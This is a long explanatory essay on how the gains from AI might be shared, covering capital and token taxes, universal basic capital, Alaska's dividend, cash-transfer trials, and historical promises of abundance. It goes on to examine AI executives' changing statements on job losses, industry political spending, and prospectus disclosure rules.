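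Most of these proposals rely on taxing capital, and a tax that raises plenty today could raise little once machines do most of the work. Growiec and colleagues examine this with a model in which output needs both physical machines, including chips and robots, and the thinking that directs them, which can come from people or AI. Neither is much use without the other. As long as some of the thinking requires people, human thinking is scarce and wages keep a stable share of income. Once AI can do all of it, thinking becomes plentiful, because software can run on any available chip. Machines then limit output, and their owners end up with nearly all the income.

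This affects which tax to choose. Suppose AI software earns $10 of every $100 of income and machines earn $30. A 20 percent tax raises $2 from software and $6 from machines. If software later earns $1 and machines earn $95, the same tax raises 20 cents from software and $19 from machines. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect a tax on the tokens a model processes to help at first but less over time. Nvidia's profits are consistent with chips being the scarce part, though a chip shortage may not last.

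They favor two long-run policies. One is a UBI paid for by taxes on capital and tied to the growth of capital income. The other is universal basic capital, which gives everyone an equal holding in the machines themselves. People receive the same amount this year whether the public owns half the machines or the government takes half of the machines' earnings and pays it out. But under the tax, a few people still own the machines, and they have a strong incentive to hide their income, move it abroad, or lobby for a UBI that grows more slowly than their profits.

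The lobbying could do the most damage, because small changes each year add up. Suppose the checks begin at 20 percent of GDP and grow three percentage points a year more slowly than the economy. After 30 years they would be worth about 8 percent of GDP.

The risk that a tax drives capital out of the country depends on how the tax works. A company with $10 billion in profit, half of it from American customers, would owe $2.5 billion under a 25 percent tax on companies based in the US, or nothing if it moved its headquarters. Under a 25 percent tax on profit from American customers, it would owe $1.25 billion wherever it was based. Growiec and colleagues report a similar proposal for collecting shares from companies, and Altman's revenue test in 2021 had the same aim. But neither proposal would stop investors from building the next data center in a country with lower taxes. International agreement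 would help, though governments that compete for data centers have a reason not to join.

Economists favor taxing land because it can't move. But natural resources, including land, earn less than 5 percent of income. Taxing all of that income away would yield at most $1.6 trillion, or about $5,900 per adult.

Growiec and colleagues also consider a tax on consumption, which Korinek and Lockwood recommended in 2026 for the period when machines are replacing some workers but not all. It falls on spending, so it doesn't discourage investment. Critics usually object that it takes a larger share of income from the poor, but poor people can still gain if the government shares out the revenue. Suppose an owner earns $1 million and spends $200,000, while a worker earns $50,000 and spends all of it. A 20 percent tax takes $40,000 from the owner, or 4 percent of his income, and $10,000 from the worker,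 or 20 percent of hers. If the government splits the $50,000 equally between them, she gets back $25,000 and is $15,000 better off. The tax fails in the long run if most output goes into building more machines, which nobody consumes.

All of this comes from a deliberately simple model, which ranks the policies but puts no numbers on them. It assumes people stay in control of AI and continue to own what it produces.

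### What Alaska's dividend shows

Alaska's Permanent Fund is the closest thing to a public wealth fund that pays people directly. The state has saved part of its oil money in the fund since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Schena values the fund at $91 billion. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025 and $1,200 in 2026, down from more than $3,200 in 2022.

That record shows that a government can pay every resident, rich or poor, for more than 40 years without requiring anything in return. But the amount can be unreliable. The payment fell by more than two-thirds in three years, and Alaska now uses the fund to help pay for its ordinary budget, so larger dividends leave less money for schools and roads. A family could treat $1,000 as a bonus but couldn't plan around an income that varied so much.

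Alaska's model is hard to copy because of the size of its savings. The fund holds about $123,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 people. A national fund with as much per person would need $42 trillion, a third more than the country's annual GDP. Alaska also started with oil the state owned, whereas a federal AI fund would have to take its first shares from someone or receive them as a gift. To meet the test promise by paying out 4 percent a year, a fund would need $1.6 million per adult.

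Norway has the richest comparable fund. Weeks puts it at around $2 trillion, which is about $360,000 per Norwegian. Paying out 4 percent would give each person $14,000 a year, still under a quarter of the test promise. Norway's parliament instead decides how much to withdraw each year and spends it on public services.

Alaska's $1,200 dividend is less than 2 percent of the test promise, so we can't use it to predict whether people would stop working if they received the full amount.

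### A thousand dollars a month

Altman helped fund a trial of larger payments, which the research group OpenResearch ran. For three years, the trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month and, for comparison, gave another 2,000 people on low incomes $50 a month. Weeks reports that those who got the larger payment worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the others and spent more on health care and education. They also felt better at first, but the improvement faded by the second year.

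The drop in work was small, about 68 hours a year. At $20 an hour, a recipient lost about $1,350 in pay while receiving $12,000. Other trials found no drop in work. According to Weeks, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people for two years and saw no significant change in employment, and in Stockton, California, full-time work rose faster among 125 people who received $500 a month than in the comparison group.

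This is evidence against a Hoover Institution article, which argues that a large UBI would ensure that millions of people never worked. It claims that if there had been a UBI in 1900, many of the farm workers whom tractors replaced would have stayed home, and the country would have produced fewer cars, washing machines and televisions. But it concedes that if AI does destroy a large share of jobs, output will soar and a UBI will be easier to afford.

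The trials can't show how much people would work if they received the test promise, which is more than five times as large as OpenResearch's payment. Scaling up the 1.3-hour drop in weekly work in proportion gives about seven hours. But people may not respond in proportion, because $5,300 a month would replace the pay from the median job, while $1,000 only helps with the bills. Participants also knew the money would end after three years, so quitting a good job would have been a mistake for most of them.

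A trial also doesn't show what happens when everyone gets the money. Nobody in the study paid higher taxes to fund the checks, and 1,000 people spread over a large area can't push up the price of housing. We also can't learn much from the trial about life after mass job loss, because its participants could still find work. But the fading boost to well-being may be a sign that cash alone might not make up for what people lose with a job.

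### Why owners would agree to share

Workers have usually been able to press for a share because owners needed them. If the town's 100 cooks strike for a day, the kitchens lose $40,000 in sales, including the $16,000 that would have gone to the owners. Each day the strike lasts makes a raise look cheaper by comparison. If robots do all the cooking, the former cooks have no work to withhold, so a strike would cost the owners nothing. Altman described this shift when he said that people might no longer be able to "outwork a GPU".

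While firms still need workers, cash payments seem more likely to strengthen workers' bargaining power than to weaken it. A cook with a guaranteed income can hold out longer in a strike and turn down a bad job. The opinion piece *Congress should create a public AI wealth fund* warns that the payments themselves would weaken workers' bargaining power. That worry makes more sense later, when the payments are most people's only income and they can't put pressure on the payers by withholding their work.

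People would still have votes, which is probably the best reason for optimism. Retired people can't strike either, yet Social Security pays tens of millions of them, and politicians are afraid to cut it. But retirees feel that they earned the money by paying in over a working life, and taxes on other people's wages cover most of the cost. A UBI for people who had never worked would have to win votes without that history, against owners with far more money to spend on politics. Schena reports that about seven in ten Americans surveyed in June liked the idea of putting half of AI companies' stock in a public fund, though the bill to do so was unlikely to pass.

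A tax on all AI companies is a more plausible way to share the money than voluntary giving. Some think that owners would share out of self-interest. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports an argument by Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, that AI companies will need customers with enough money to buy what AI produces. That reason to share is stronger for owners as a group than for any one of them. If one AI company gave away $1 billion and people spent two cents of each dollar on its products, it would get $20 million back, so each company would do better to let the others pay. Even as a group, owners might not need other customers in the long run if their machines could make whatever they wanted.

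Fear of unrest is another motive for sharing the wealth. Amodei told Axios in January that if it isn't shared properly, "you're going to get a mob coming for you" (quoted in Weeks). Unrest has pushed governments into reform before, but owners can also respond by paying for more security, and people would have to live through the unrest first.

So it matters when people get their share. If checks are promised only once AI has made everyone rich, people would have to wait until they have the least power to enforce the promise. Shares handed out now would be harder to take back later, since their owners would have property rights as well as votes. Anthropic wants to start capital accounts before job losses are visible, though its reason is that the savings need time to grow. The accounts Congress created in 2025 start with $1,000 for each newborn. At 7 percent a year, that would grow to about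 $3,400 by the time the child turns 18, enough to pay the test promise for 19 days.

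## Compare it with earlier promises of abundance

The case for handing out shares early depends on a guess about what owners will do once machines have made them rich. Earlier promises of abundance provide some evidence, because machines have sometimes fulfilled them.

| Case | What people were told | What arrived | Who received it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes, 1930 | Living standards four to eight times higher, and a 15-hour week, by 2030 | The output, but not the short week | People on average, though typical US families gained much less after 1973 | About 80 years for a fivefold rise in Britain |
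| Strauss, 1954 | Electricity "too cheap to meter" | Nuclear power at an ordinary price | Nobody got unmetered power | Still not here after 72 years |
| British factories, 1780–1900 | Machines do not reduce the demand for workers | Much more output | Owners first, though historians disagree | About 60 years before wages kept up with output |
| Artificial light, since 1800 | No famous promise | Light at a tiny fraction of its old price | Nearly everyone who buys light | A century for the first 25-fold fall |

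### Keynes and the 15-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He was writing during a depression, but his prediction required growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year per person. He assumed there would be no important wars and no large rise in population. A world war began nine years later, but output still grew as fast as he had predicted. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, puts British GDP per person in 2011 at just over five times its 1931 level. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, found the US on track for an eightfold increase.

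Keynes expected people to take much of the gain as free time. He thought they would soon satisfy the needs that don't depend on what their neighbors have, such as food and warmth, and then turn to other things. Fifteen hours a week would be enough for anyone who still wanted to work. He was extending a real trend. The American full-time workweek fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970. Then it stopped falling, and in 2012 it was 38.5 hours, the same as in 1980.

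Friedman thinks the main reason is that typical families stopped receiving the gains. After inflation, the median American family's income grew 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, but only 0.3 percent a year from 1973 to 2012, or about 12 percent in all. A family content with its 1973 living standard could have cut its hours by only about a tenth. Today, a median full-time worker who went from 39 hours a week to 15 at the same hourly pay would earn about $24,600 a year instead of $64,064.

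The economics writer Noah Smith disputes this picture of pay. In *Book review*, his Noahpinion critique of *Power and Progress*, he points out that hourly compensation, including benefits, has risen fairly steadily since 1973. Both can be right, because Friedman's figures cover only wages and money income. But workers can't use a raise to work fewer days if it comes as more expensive health insurance.

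Stagnant incomes also don't explain why well-paid people work so much. Crafts reports that highly educated British men worked longer hours in 2014 than forty years earlier, and longer than men with little education. If slow income growth were the only reason for long hours, the people who did best should have cut their hours most. But a lawyer loses far more pay than a cook by taking an hour off, and the Harvard economist Richard Freeman, quoted by Econlib, says Keynes underestimated how strongly pay drives even comfortable people to work long and hard.

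Other economists point to new products that people want to buy and to the wish to keep up with others. Keynes himself admitted that the desire to be ahead of other people might be insatiable. Friedman adds that jobs have become safer and more pleasant, but he doubts that this explains the sudden halt, because people were leaving farms and dangerous factories long before 1970.

Crafts argues that much of the free time did arrive, but late in life. In 1931, a British man of 20 could expect 169,152 hours of leisure and unpaid work at home over the rest of his life. In 2011, a man of that age could expect 267,959, or 58 percent more, and more than two-thirds of the extra hours came in retirement. Leisure alone rose less, by 37 to 48 percent, because men now do more housework. Crafts thinks the 58 percent rise is more than Keynes would have predicted, since experts in the 1930s didn't expect life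 expectancy in old age to rise much. Saving for retirement is one reason people can't live on 15 hours' work a week now.

Musk says work will become optional. Work is already optional for many older people, largely because governments and employers set up pensions. Keynes gave a date and a range for output, so anyone can check that part of his forecast, but he did not explain how the gains would reach ordinary workers.

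### "Too cheap to meter"

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" in their homes. Altman now uses the same phrase about intelligence.

People still argue about what Strauss meant. Nuclear plants work by fission, which splits atoms. The commission was also secretly researching fusion, which joins them, and an industry group argued in 1980 that Strauss had fusion in mind but couldn't say so. In *Too Cheap to Meter*, Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, finds no sign in Strauss's papers that he meant fusion. When reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from atomic reactors a few days after the speech, he repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". A year later he described fusion as a very distant prospect. So he almost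 certainly meant fission. But he had told the science writers that he was speaking for himself, and the power industry thought he was wrong.

The president of one electric company called the idea "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel accounts for $20 of a $100 bill, free fuel still leaves $80 to pay. Nuclear power today also has large costs besides fuel. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, and can produce roughly 17 billion kilowatt-hours a year. A 7 percent return for investors would take $2.45 billion a year, or about 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, before the cost of fuel, staff or power lines. Older plants that have paid off their construction costs run much more cheaply, but their customers still pay for each kilowatt-hour they use.

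Even unmetered power would not have been free. Strauss compared it to water, which many households then got without a meter but still paid for. A company stops metering when an extra unit costs too little to be worth counting, but it can still charge a large flat fee to cover the plant. AI companies could do the same, since a single answer may cost almost nothing while the chips, data centers and power stations cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

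### British workers and the first factories

In 1819 David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, assured Parliament that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labour". He changed his mind within two years. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) think what was happening to cotton weavers persuaded him.

The best-known figures for the whole economy come from Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009). From 1780 to 1840, output per British worker rose by 46 percent while real wages rose by 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent, so wages had nearly caught up by the end of the century. If the 1780–1840 pattern were repeated, today's median pay would rise to about $71,800 after 60 years, instead of the $93,500 it would reach if it grew as fast as output.

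Allen's explanation is that the new technology needed a great deal of capital, and capital was scarce. The return on capital rose from about 10 percent a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners invested part of those profits in more machines, and once they had built enough, wages grew along with output. In the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, pay also does worst when firms can't add machines quickly.

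Historians disagree much more, though, about how much real wages rose than about how much output per worker rose. For output per worker, Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, calculates that Allen's own method gives a rise of 39 percent, not 46.

| Source of the wage estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 | Wage rise as a share of the 39% rise in output |
|---|---|---|
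| Feinstein | 12% | 31% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's prices | 18% | 46% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | 90% |
| Clark | 46.5% | 119% |

By Clark's numbers, workers did better than the economy as a whole. Allen finds Clark's series unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher estimates. But Allen estimates that labor's share of income fell from about 60 percent to about half, while Crafts finds that it changed little and that profits grew at the expense of landowners' rents.

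Two accounts can use the same wages and still differ because they compare them with different prices. Suppose a mill worker still earns ten shillings a week after the price of cloth halves, while the price of bread stays the same. The mill must now sell twice as much cloth to cover her wage, so labor's share of what it produces may hold up, but she can buy no more bread than before. Much of the cheap cotton went abroad, so foreign customers received part of the gain.

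Crafts also thinks wages grew slowly mostly because productivity grew slowly, by an average of less than 0.4 percent a year before 1830, while the population was growing quickly. He estimates that population growth on that scale would once have cut wages by about a quarter, so even a small rise was a good result.

There is no such dispute about the hand-loom weavers. Spinning machines had made yarn cheap, and displaced spinners found well-paid work weaving it at home. Then weavers' pay fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820, and its buying power more than halved, while factory workers' pay stayed at about 120 pence. The power loom is usually blamed, but it can't be the only cause, because in 1820 Britain had only about 14,000 power looms and 240,000 people still wove by hand. Weaving was easy to learn, so too many people may have been competing for the work before power looms became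 common.

### The price of light

In the 1990s the economist William Nordhaus burned wood in a fire and sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and measured the brightness with a light meter. He wanted to track the price of light, however people made it. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* gives his results in terms of 60-hour weeks of work. A week spent gathering and chopping wood would produce as much light as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes. A week's wages would have bought ten days of light from an electric bulb in 1900, and 52 years of it by the early 1990s.

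By Nordhaus's estimates, given on the website Human Progress, the amount of light a modern bulb gives in about an hour took 5.4 hours of work to buy in 1800, 0.22 hours in 1900 and 0.00012 hours, or less than half a second, in 1992. That is a 45,000-fold fall, but part of it is due to higher wages. In Britain, according to *Seven centuries of energy services*, the price of light fell more than 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, while GDP per person rose 15-fold. Measuring prices in hours of work can therefore mislead when the promise is about people who have no work, because they benefit from cheaper light but not from higher wages.

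Customers received most of the benefit. People in Britain use 6,500 times as much light per person as in 1800. Visualizing Energy's *How did people benefit from energy transitions in the United Kingdom?* reports estimates of consumer surplus, the difference between what people would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. The surplus from lighting rose from 1 percent of GDP in 1800 to 10 percent in 1900 and 13 percent in 1950. Like the benefit of a free chatbot, this surplus made people better off but did not give them money for rent.

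It is less clear whether cheap light left people with more money for other things. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) cites work by Jeff Tsao and colleagues at Sandia, a US government laboratory, who found that the world has spent a steady 0.72 percent of its GDP on light for 300 years. People used each saving to buy more light. But the British figures imply that spending on light per person roughly doubled while incomes rose 15-fold, so light's share of income fell by more than 80 percent. In Song's terms, light became abundant in Britain but only cheap in the world as a whole.

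Computing has followed a similar path, but faster. The price of using a model as good as the original ChatGPT fell nearly 300-fold in two years, while the price of light took a century to fall 25-fold. Cheaper AI at a fixed level of quality is therefore the part of the abundance promise with the best precedent.

### What separated shared gains from delayed ones

Light became cheap for everyone because candle makers, gas companies, kerosene sellers and electric companies competed for the same customers. Buyers didn't need unions or votes to benefit, only a little money. Competition helped weavers much less because they were competing with each other for work, and a weaver who accepted less pay to get it drove down the pay of the others.

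New work helped displaced workers when there was enough of it. By about 1795, machines had cut the labor needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton from more than 50,000 hours to 300, but displaced spinners could become weavers. When weavers were displaced, they had no comparable work to move into. Acemoglu and Johnson say new kinds of work spread widely only after about 1850, which fits Allen's account of when wages caught up.

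They also think power matters. In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, they argue that technology raises most people's living standards only if it creates new tasks for workers and workers can claim a share of the gains. In early industrial Britain, fewer than one man in ten could vote and the law stopped workers from bargaining together. According to a short review in Publishers Weekly, the book's example of success is the decades after the Second World War, when strong unions, regulation and more enlightened managers ensured that automation also brought better jobs. By Friedman's figures, the average hourly wage of nonsupervisory workers, in 2013 dollars, rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973, then slipped to $20.13 by 2013.

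But Friedman doubts that unions or American laws explain much of the later slowdown, because inequality has widened in all the major industrial countries. He reports that most economists put more weight on technology that raised the value of some skills and lowered the value of others. A cause shared by all these countries could still hurt workers more where they had less protection.

Smith's main objection to the book is historical. He argues, citing Crafts, that wages in early industrial Britain grew slowly because productivity grew slowly. He also points out that Chinese garment workers used descendants of the British looms of that period while their pay soared. The Chinese case shows that looms don't have to make workers poor, but it doesn't refute Acemoglu and Johnson, who say the result depends on where and how people use a technology. China was selling to a huge world market, and many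 of its garment workers had come from poorly paid farm work, whereas the British weavers had been well paid.

Smith makes a stronger case against the book's proposal that society should steer inventors toward technology that helps workers. He finds no example in the book of a government or union doing this, and he asks how anyone could know an invention's effects in advance. Experts expected AI to replace radiologists, for example, but demand for them boomed. Paul Seabright, an economist at the Toulouse School of Economics, agrees in the TLS (2023) that such effects are hard to predict, because almost every technology helps some groups and replaces others. Smith would rather let people invent what they like and then raise workers' share, through bargaining across whole industries or wage subsidies funded by taxes on capital.

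Seabright also corrects the book's account of medieval peasants. Their pay in Western Europe rose substantially after the Black Death, even though they had no vote, because employers were short of workers. It fell again more than a century later as the population grew.

We can't estimate the odds that a promise of abundance will come true from four cases. People remember "too cheap to meter" because it failed, and Nordhaus chose light partly because it shows how badly ordinary price statistics can miss progress. The many forecasts people have forgotten might give a different picture.

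### Why AI may not fit

In all these cases, people still had work that machines couldn't do. As Americans left farming, many moved into office jobs, and more than a third of workers are now professionals or managers, up from less than 5 percent in 1870. Those are among the jobs that AI is learning to do first. If it can also learn whatever new jobs people invent, workers may have no other work to move into. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI creates no new tasks for people.

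Allen's explanation for the recovery in wages also depends on machines needing people, and robots that work on their own would not need them. Ricardo wrote in an 1821 letter that if machines could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labour".

Crafts warns against using the industrial revolution as a model for AI, because productivity grew much more slowly then than people now expect it to grow with AI. This also weakens the reassuring claim that wages always catch up eventually.

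Some differences favor today's workers. Nearly all adults can vote, and governments already run large pension and welfare systems. The delay could also be shorter. Allen's pause lasted until output per worker had risen by 46 percent, a rise that would take 15 years at 2.5 percent annual growth but less than three at 15 percent. Faster growth would shorten the delay only if the delay comes from the time it takes to build machines. British workers also had to win the vote and the right to bargain, and faster machines would not have made Parliament grant these sooner.

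## Ask what the promise does for the people making it

Nobody ever got the unmetered electricity that Lewis Strauss promised, but a promise can help the people who make it long before anyone learns whether it was true. Sociologists have studied this since the 1990s. *Promising Technology*, the 1993 thesis of the Dutch researcher Harro van Lente, describes how promises turn into obligations. Engineers say that a technology will do something useful, and funders pay them to work on it. Once enough people accept the promise, the engineers have to pursue it and their rivals can't safely ignore it. Moore's law, the forecast that Altman borrowed for the title of his 2021 essay, came true partly for this reason. Each chipmaker expected its rivals to meet the forecast, so it spent enough to keep up.

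Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente reviewed this research in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). In their account, expectations bring in money and staff and make a project look legitimate before it has a product, and disappointment can later damage a whole field. They also discuss the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's observation that people who build a technology usually know its weak points, while those who have committed to it without building it tend to be the most certain that it works.

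Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim study promises that whole countries adopt, which they call "sociotechnical imaginaries". These are shared visions of a good future that institutions uphold and expect science to deliver. In a 2009 comparison of nuclear power, they found that the US government presented itself mainly as the regulator that would contain a dangerous technology, while South Korea's government treated nuclear power as a way to build the nation. By their definition, a chief executive's forecast becomes an imaginary only when governments start to plan around it.

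Suppose an inventor tells the town of cooks that her robots will make meals free in ten years. Investors pay $5 million for a tenth of her company, the council lets her build on public land, and the kitchens sign up for trials. Her remaining 90 percent is now worth $45 million on paper, though no robot has cooked a meal yet. She may be sincere, and the robots may work.

### What each audience can give

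Investors can provide money, often long before sales do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate. The commitments make sense only if revenue grows enormously, so the company needs investors who believe that it will. That belief has some basis, since revenue had grown by 45 percent in three months.

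Voters and regulators can approve land and power for data centers and support laws that leave AI companies alone. To them, the promise of abundance is an argument against delay, because a slower industry would mean a longer wait for cures and cheap goods.

Employers can buy AI, and they mostly hear that it will save them money on wages, which is hard to reconcile with what workers hear. In the automated town, a salesman could tell the kitchen owners that robots will cut their wage bill from $6 million to $3 million, and tell the cooks that everyone will be well off. Both statements can be true only if somebody moves money from the owners to the cooks. Employers also soon find out whether the savings are real. Uber's chief operating officer said AI costs were getting "harder to justify", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*.

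A promise of high income can win patience from workers facing displacement. It makes a layoff look like a step toward something better, provided they wait for a payment from the Treasury. These workers are also the last to learn whether the promise will be kept, and by then they may have lost the jobs that would have let them strike.

A promise can also constrain the people who make it, as van Lente found. OpenAI proposed its public wealth fund two months before Senator Sanders introduced his bill for a much larger one. Public ownership was not only OpenAI's idea, but having praised it, the company will find it harder to call the senator's version absurd.

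### The change of message on jobs

In 2025 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic predicted heavy job losses, though both sounded calmer a year later. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In July, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that some kinds of work, such as customer support, would be "totally, totally gone".

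| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 11, 2026 | Altman still expects a "painful adjustment" |
| March 27 | Reports that Anthropic may list its shares as soon as October |
| April 30 | Altman says he believes less strongly in UBI |
| May | Amodei describes automation as a productivity multiplier |
| May 26 | Altman says he is "delighted to be wrong" about job losses |
| Same week | Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah warns of displacement "at very large scale" |
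| June 1 | Anthropic confidentially submits a draft of its share prospectus |
| June | Amodei writes that much of the labor force may need long-term income support |
| October 26 | Anthropic publishes its prospectus |

Altman attributed his change of view to new data on jobs. He told the head of an Australian bank that he had expected more entry-level office jobs to be gone by then. Some evidence supported the rethink. Axios reports that openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed had risen by over 18 percent in a year, while all openings had fallen by 4.3 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman is now "pretty sure" AI is net job-creating* cites a study that found the slump among programmers and copywriters began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT.

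But the data don't support everything Altman said. The evidence of harm is strongest for entry-level jobs, and the gap for young workers in the ADP payroll records had widened over the past year. Besides saying that losses were smaller than he had feared, Altman said he was "pretty sure" AI had created more jobs than it had destroyed. That claim would need evidence on both gains and losses, but the figure Axios cites from LinkedIn, about 1.3 million new postings, counts only gains.

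He also gave a more personal reason. After letting AI answer his Slack messages and email, he found that he cared about the human contact, according to *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (Small, 2026). That fits Imas's idea that people will pay for human attention. But it is weak evidence of what a company will do with its call center, where the employer saves the wages and the customer loses the human contact.

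Amodei's reason was that if AI does 90 percent of a job, a worker can spend all her time on the other 10 percent and finish ten times as much. She keeps her job if customers want ten times as much. This argument is sound, but it was equally sound in May 2025, so it can't explain why he changed his emphasis a year later. New data couldn't have refuted his forecast by then either, because the forecast runs until 2030.

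Public hostility explains the timing somewhat better. In Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot*, Noah Smith recalls arguing in March that the industry was in effect promising to put people on welfare forever and perhaps kill them. Polls had turned against AI, and politicians had begun to talk about nationalizing the big labs. Altman called other AI chiefs "tone-deaf" for saying their products would take people's jobs. That criticizes how the warnings sound, and would apply even if they were accurate. Still, hostility had been growing for a long time, so it gives companies a reason to soften the message at some point in 2026, but not in any particular week.

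The share listings fit the dates most closely. Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) described Anthropic as racing OpenAI to an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Small reports that Altman spoke in May as OpenAI prepared a confidential filing for a listing that could value it at $1 trillion. Anthropic (2026) announced its own draft filing six days later.

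A listing could just as well give executives a reason to emphasize job losses. Smith says that talk of replacing workers may appeal to investors, who hope to profit from lower labor costs. A company that could do a tenth of the country's paid work would have a market of up to $1.2 trillion a year. A listing gives executives a reason to play down job losses mainly if they fear that angry voters will bring regulation or nationalization, which would hurt the share price. So this explanation depends on the one about hostility.

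OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same data, the same public and the same calendar, but Anthropic kept warning about job losses. Olah spoke at the Vatican within days of Altman's remark, Amodei published his essay on income support in June, and the economic scenarios Anthropic released later in the year include one with heavy job losses among cognitive workers. So none of the three pressures was enough to stop a company that wanted to keep talking about job losses. Smith suggests that rivalry may explain the difference. If Anthropic is known for saying that AI will replace people, OpenAI can present itself as the company whose AI helps them.

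The most likely explanation for Altman's change is that hostility gave him a reason to make it, the weak job data let him make it honestly, and the coming listing made hostility more damaging. Amodei's change needs less explaining, since he was warning again within weeks.

Timelines like this one can mislead. So much happened in the spring of 2026 that almost any remark would have come within a month of something suspicious. Musk was already talking about universal high income in 2023, so the timing of his post about federal checks is less telling than it looks, even though he wrote it in the same month that SpaceX confidentially filed for its own listing, which Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) dates to April 1. The choice of starting point matters too. Altman wrote in 2024, "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do", and said much the same in 2025. His view in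 May 2026 is a smaller change from those statements than from his remark about customer support.

### What the industry's political money bought

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest, began in August 2025 with $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Fortune (2025). It supports light regulation and a single national law that would override state rules. All of the $25 million it raised in the first quarter of 2026 came from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

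Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, runs advertisements about policy and doesn't have to name its donors. At its launch, the organizers said they would "highlight the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities" and planned to spend at least $10 million by the spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. The two groups together planned to spend $140 million during the midterms (Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky*), which is about 52 cents per US adult.

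Build American AI then turned to data centers, the big buildings full of chips that many communities were trying to keep out. It had about $50 million and started in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* describes a local, modest sales pitch in which companies would pay for the infrastructure they use, towns would collect tax revenue, and communities would have a choice. A voter can check those claims against a tax or electricity bill, but can't check the promise of an age of abundance that way.

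Anthropic's money went mostly to Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that the network's nonprofit arm received $20 million from Anthropic and that Amodei gave the network's super PAC $1 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, $21.3 million of it on a single candidate, Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written a state AI safety law. Leading the Future opposed him and he lost, but the Democrat who beat him had also campaigned on AI safety.

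By the autumn the industry was avoiding close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The largest such spending was the $4.8 million that Leading the Future's network put behind Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). That night voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

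Some of the election statistics make the defeat look bigger than it was. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nine losses in the first twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. But those figures combine AI and cryptocurrency spending, and crypto companies spent more than $64 million in Ohio alone. White's figure for South Carolina, nearly $4.1 million, is also lower than Stan's.

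Victories can be just as misleading. White explains that industry groups like to back near-certain winners, which earns them goodwill and a high success rate. If a group supports 20 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning anyway, about 19 will win even if its support changes no votes. The goodwill of those 19 members of Congress may still be worth the money, but it doesn't show up in election results.

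Opponents of the industry also advertised. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats and their allies used messages about holding technology companies to account, and cites estimates of $60 million in spending. It found two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to keep running on this theme, so it has a reason to present the message as one that wins elections.

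### What the companies put in writing

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public has to file a prospectus as part of a document called an S-1. If the prospectus contains an important falsehood or a misleading omission, buyers can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Shareholders can also sue over an executive's exaggerations on stage, but they generally have to show that the executive knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. The list of risks in the prospectus also protects the company, because investors can't easily claim they weren't warned about a risk that is on it. Wang (2026) reports that SpaceX said in an early version of its filing that the technologies behind its planned space data centers were unproven and might never be commercially viable, while Musk was describing them far more confidently in public.

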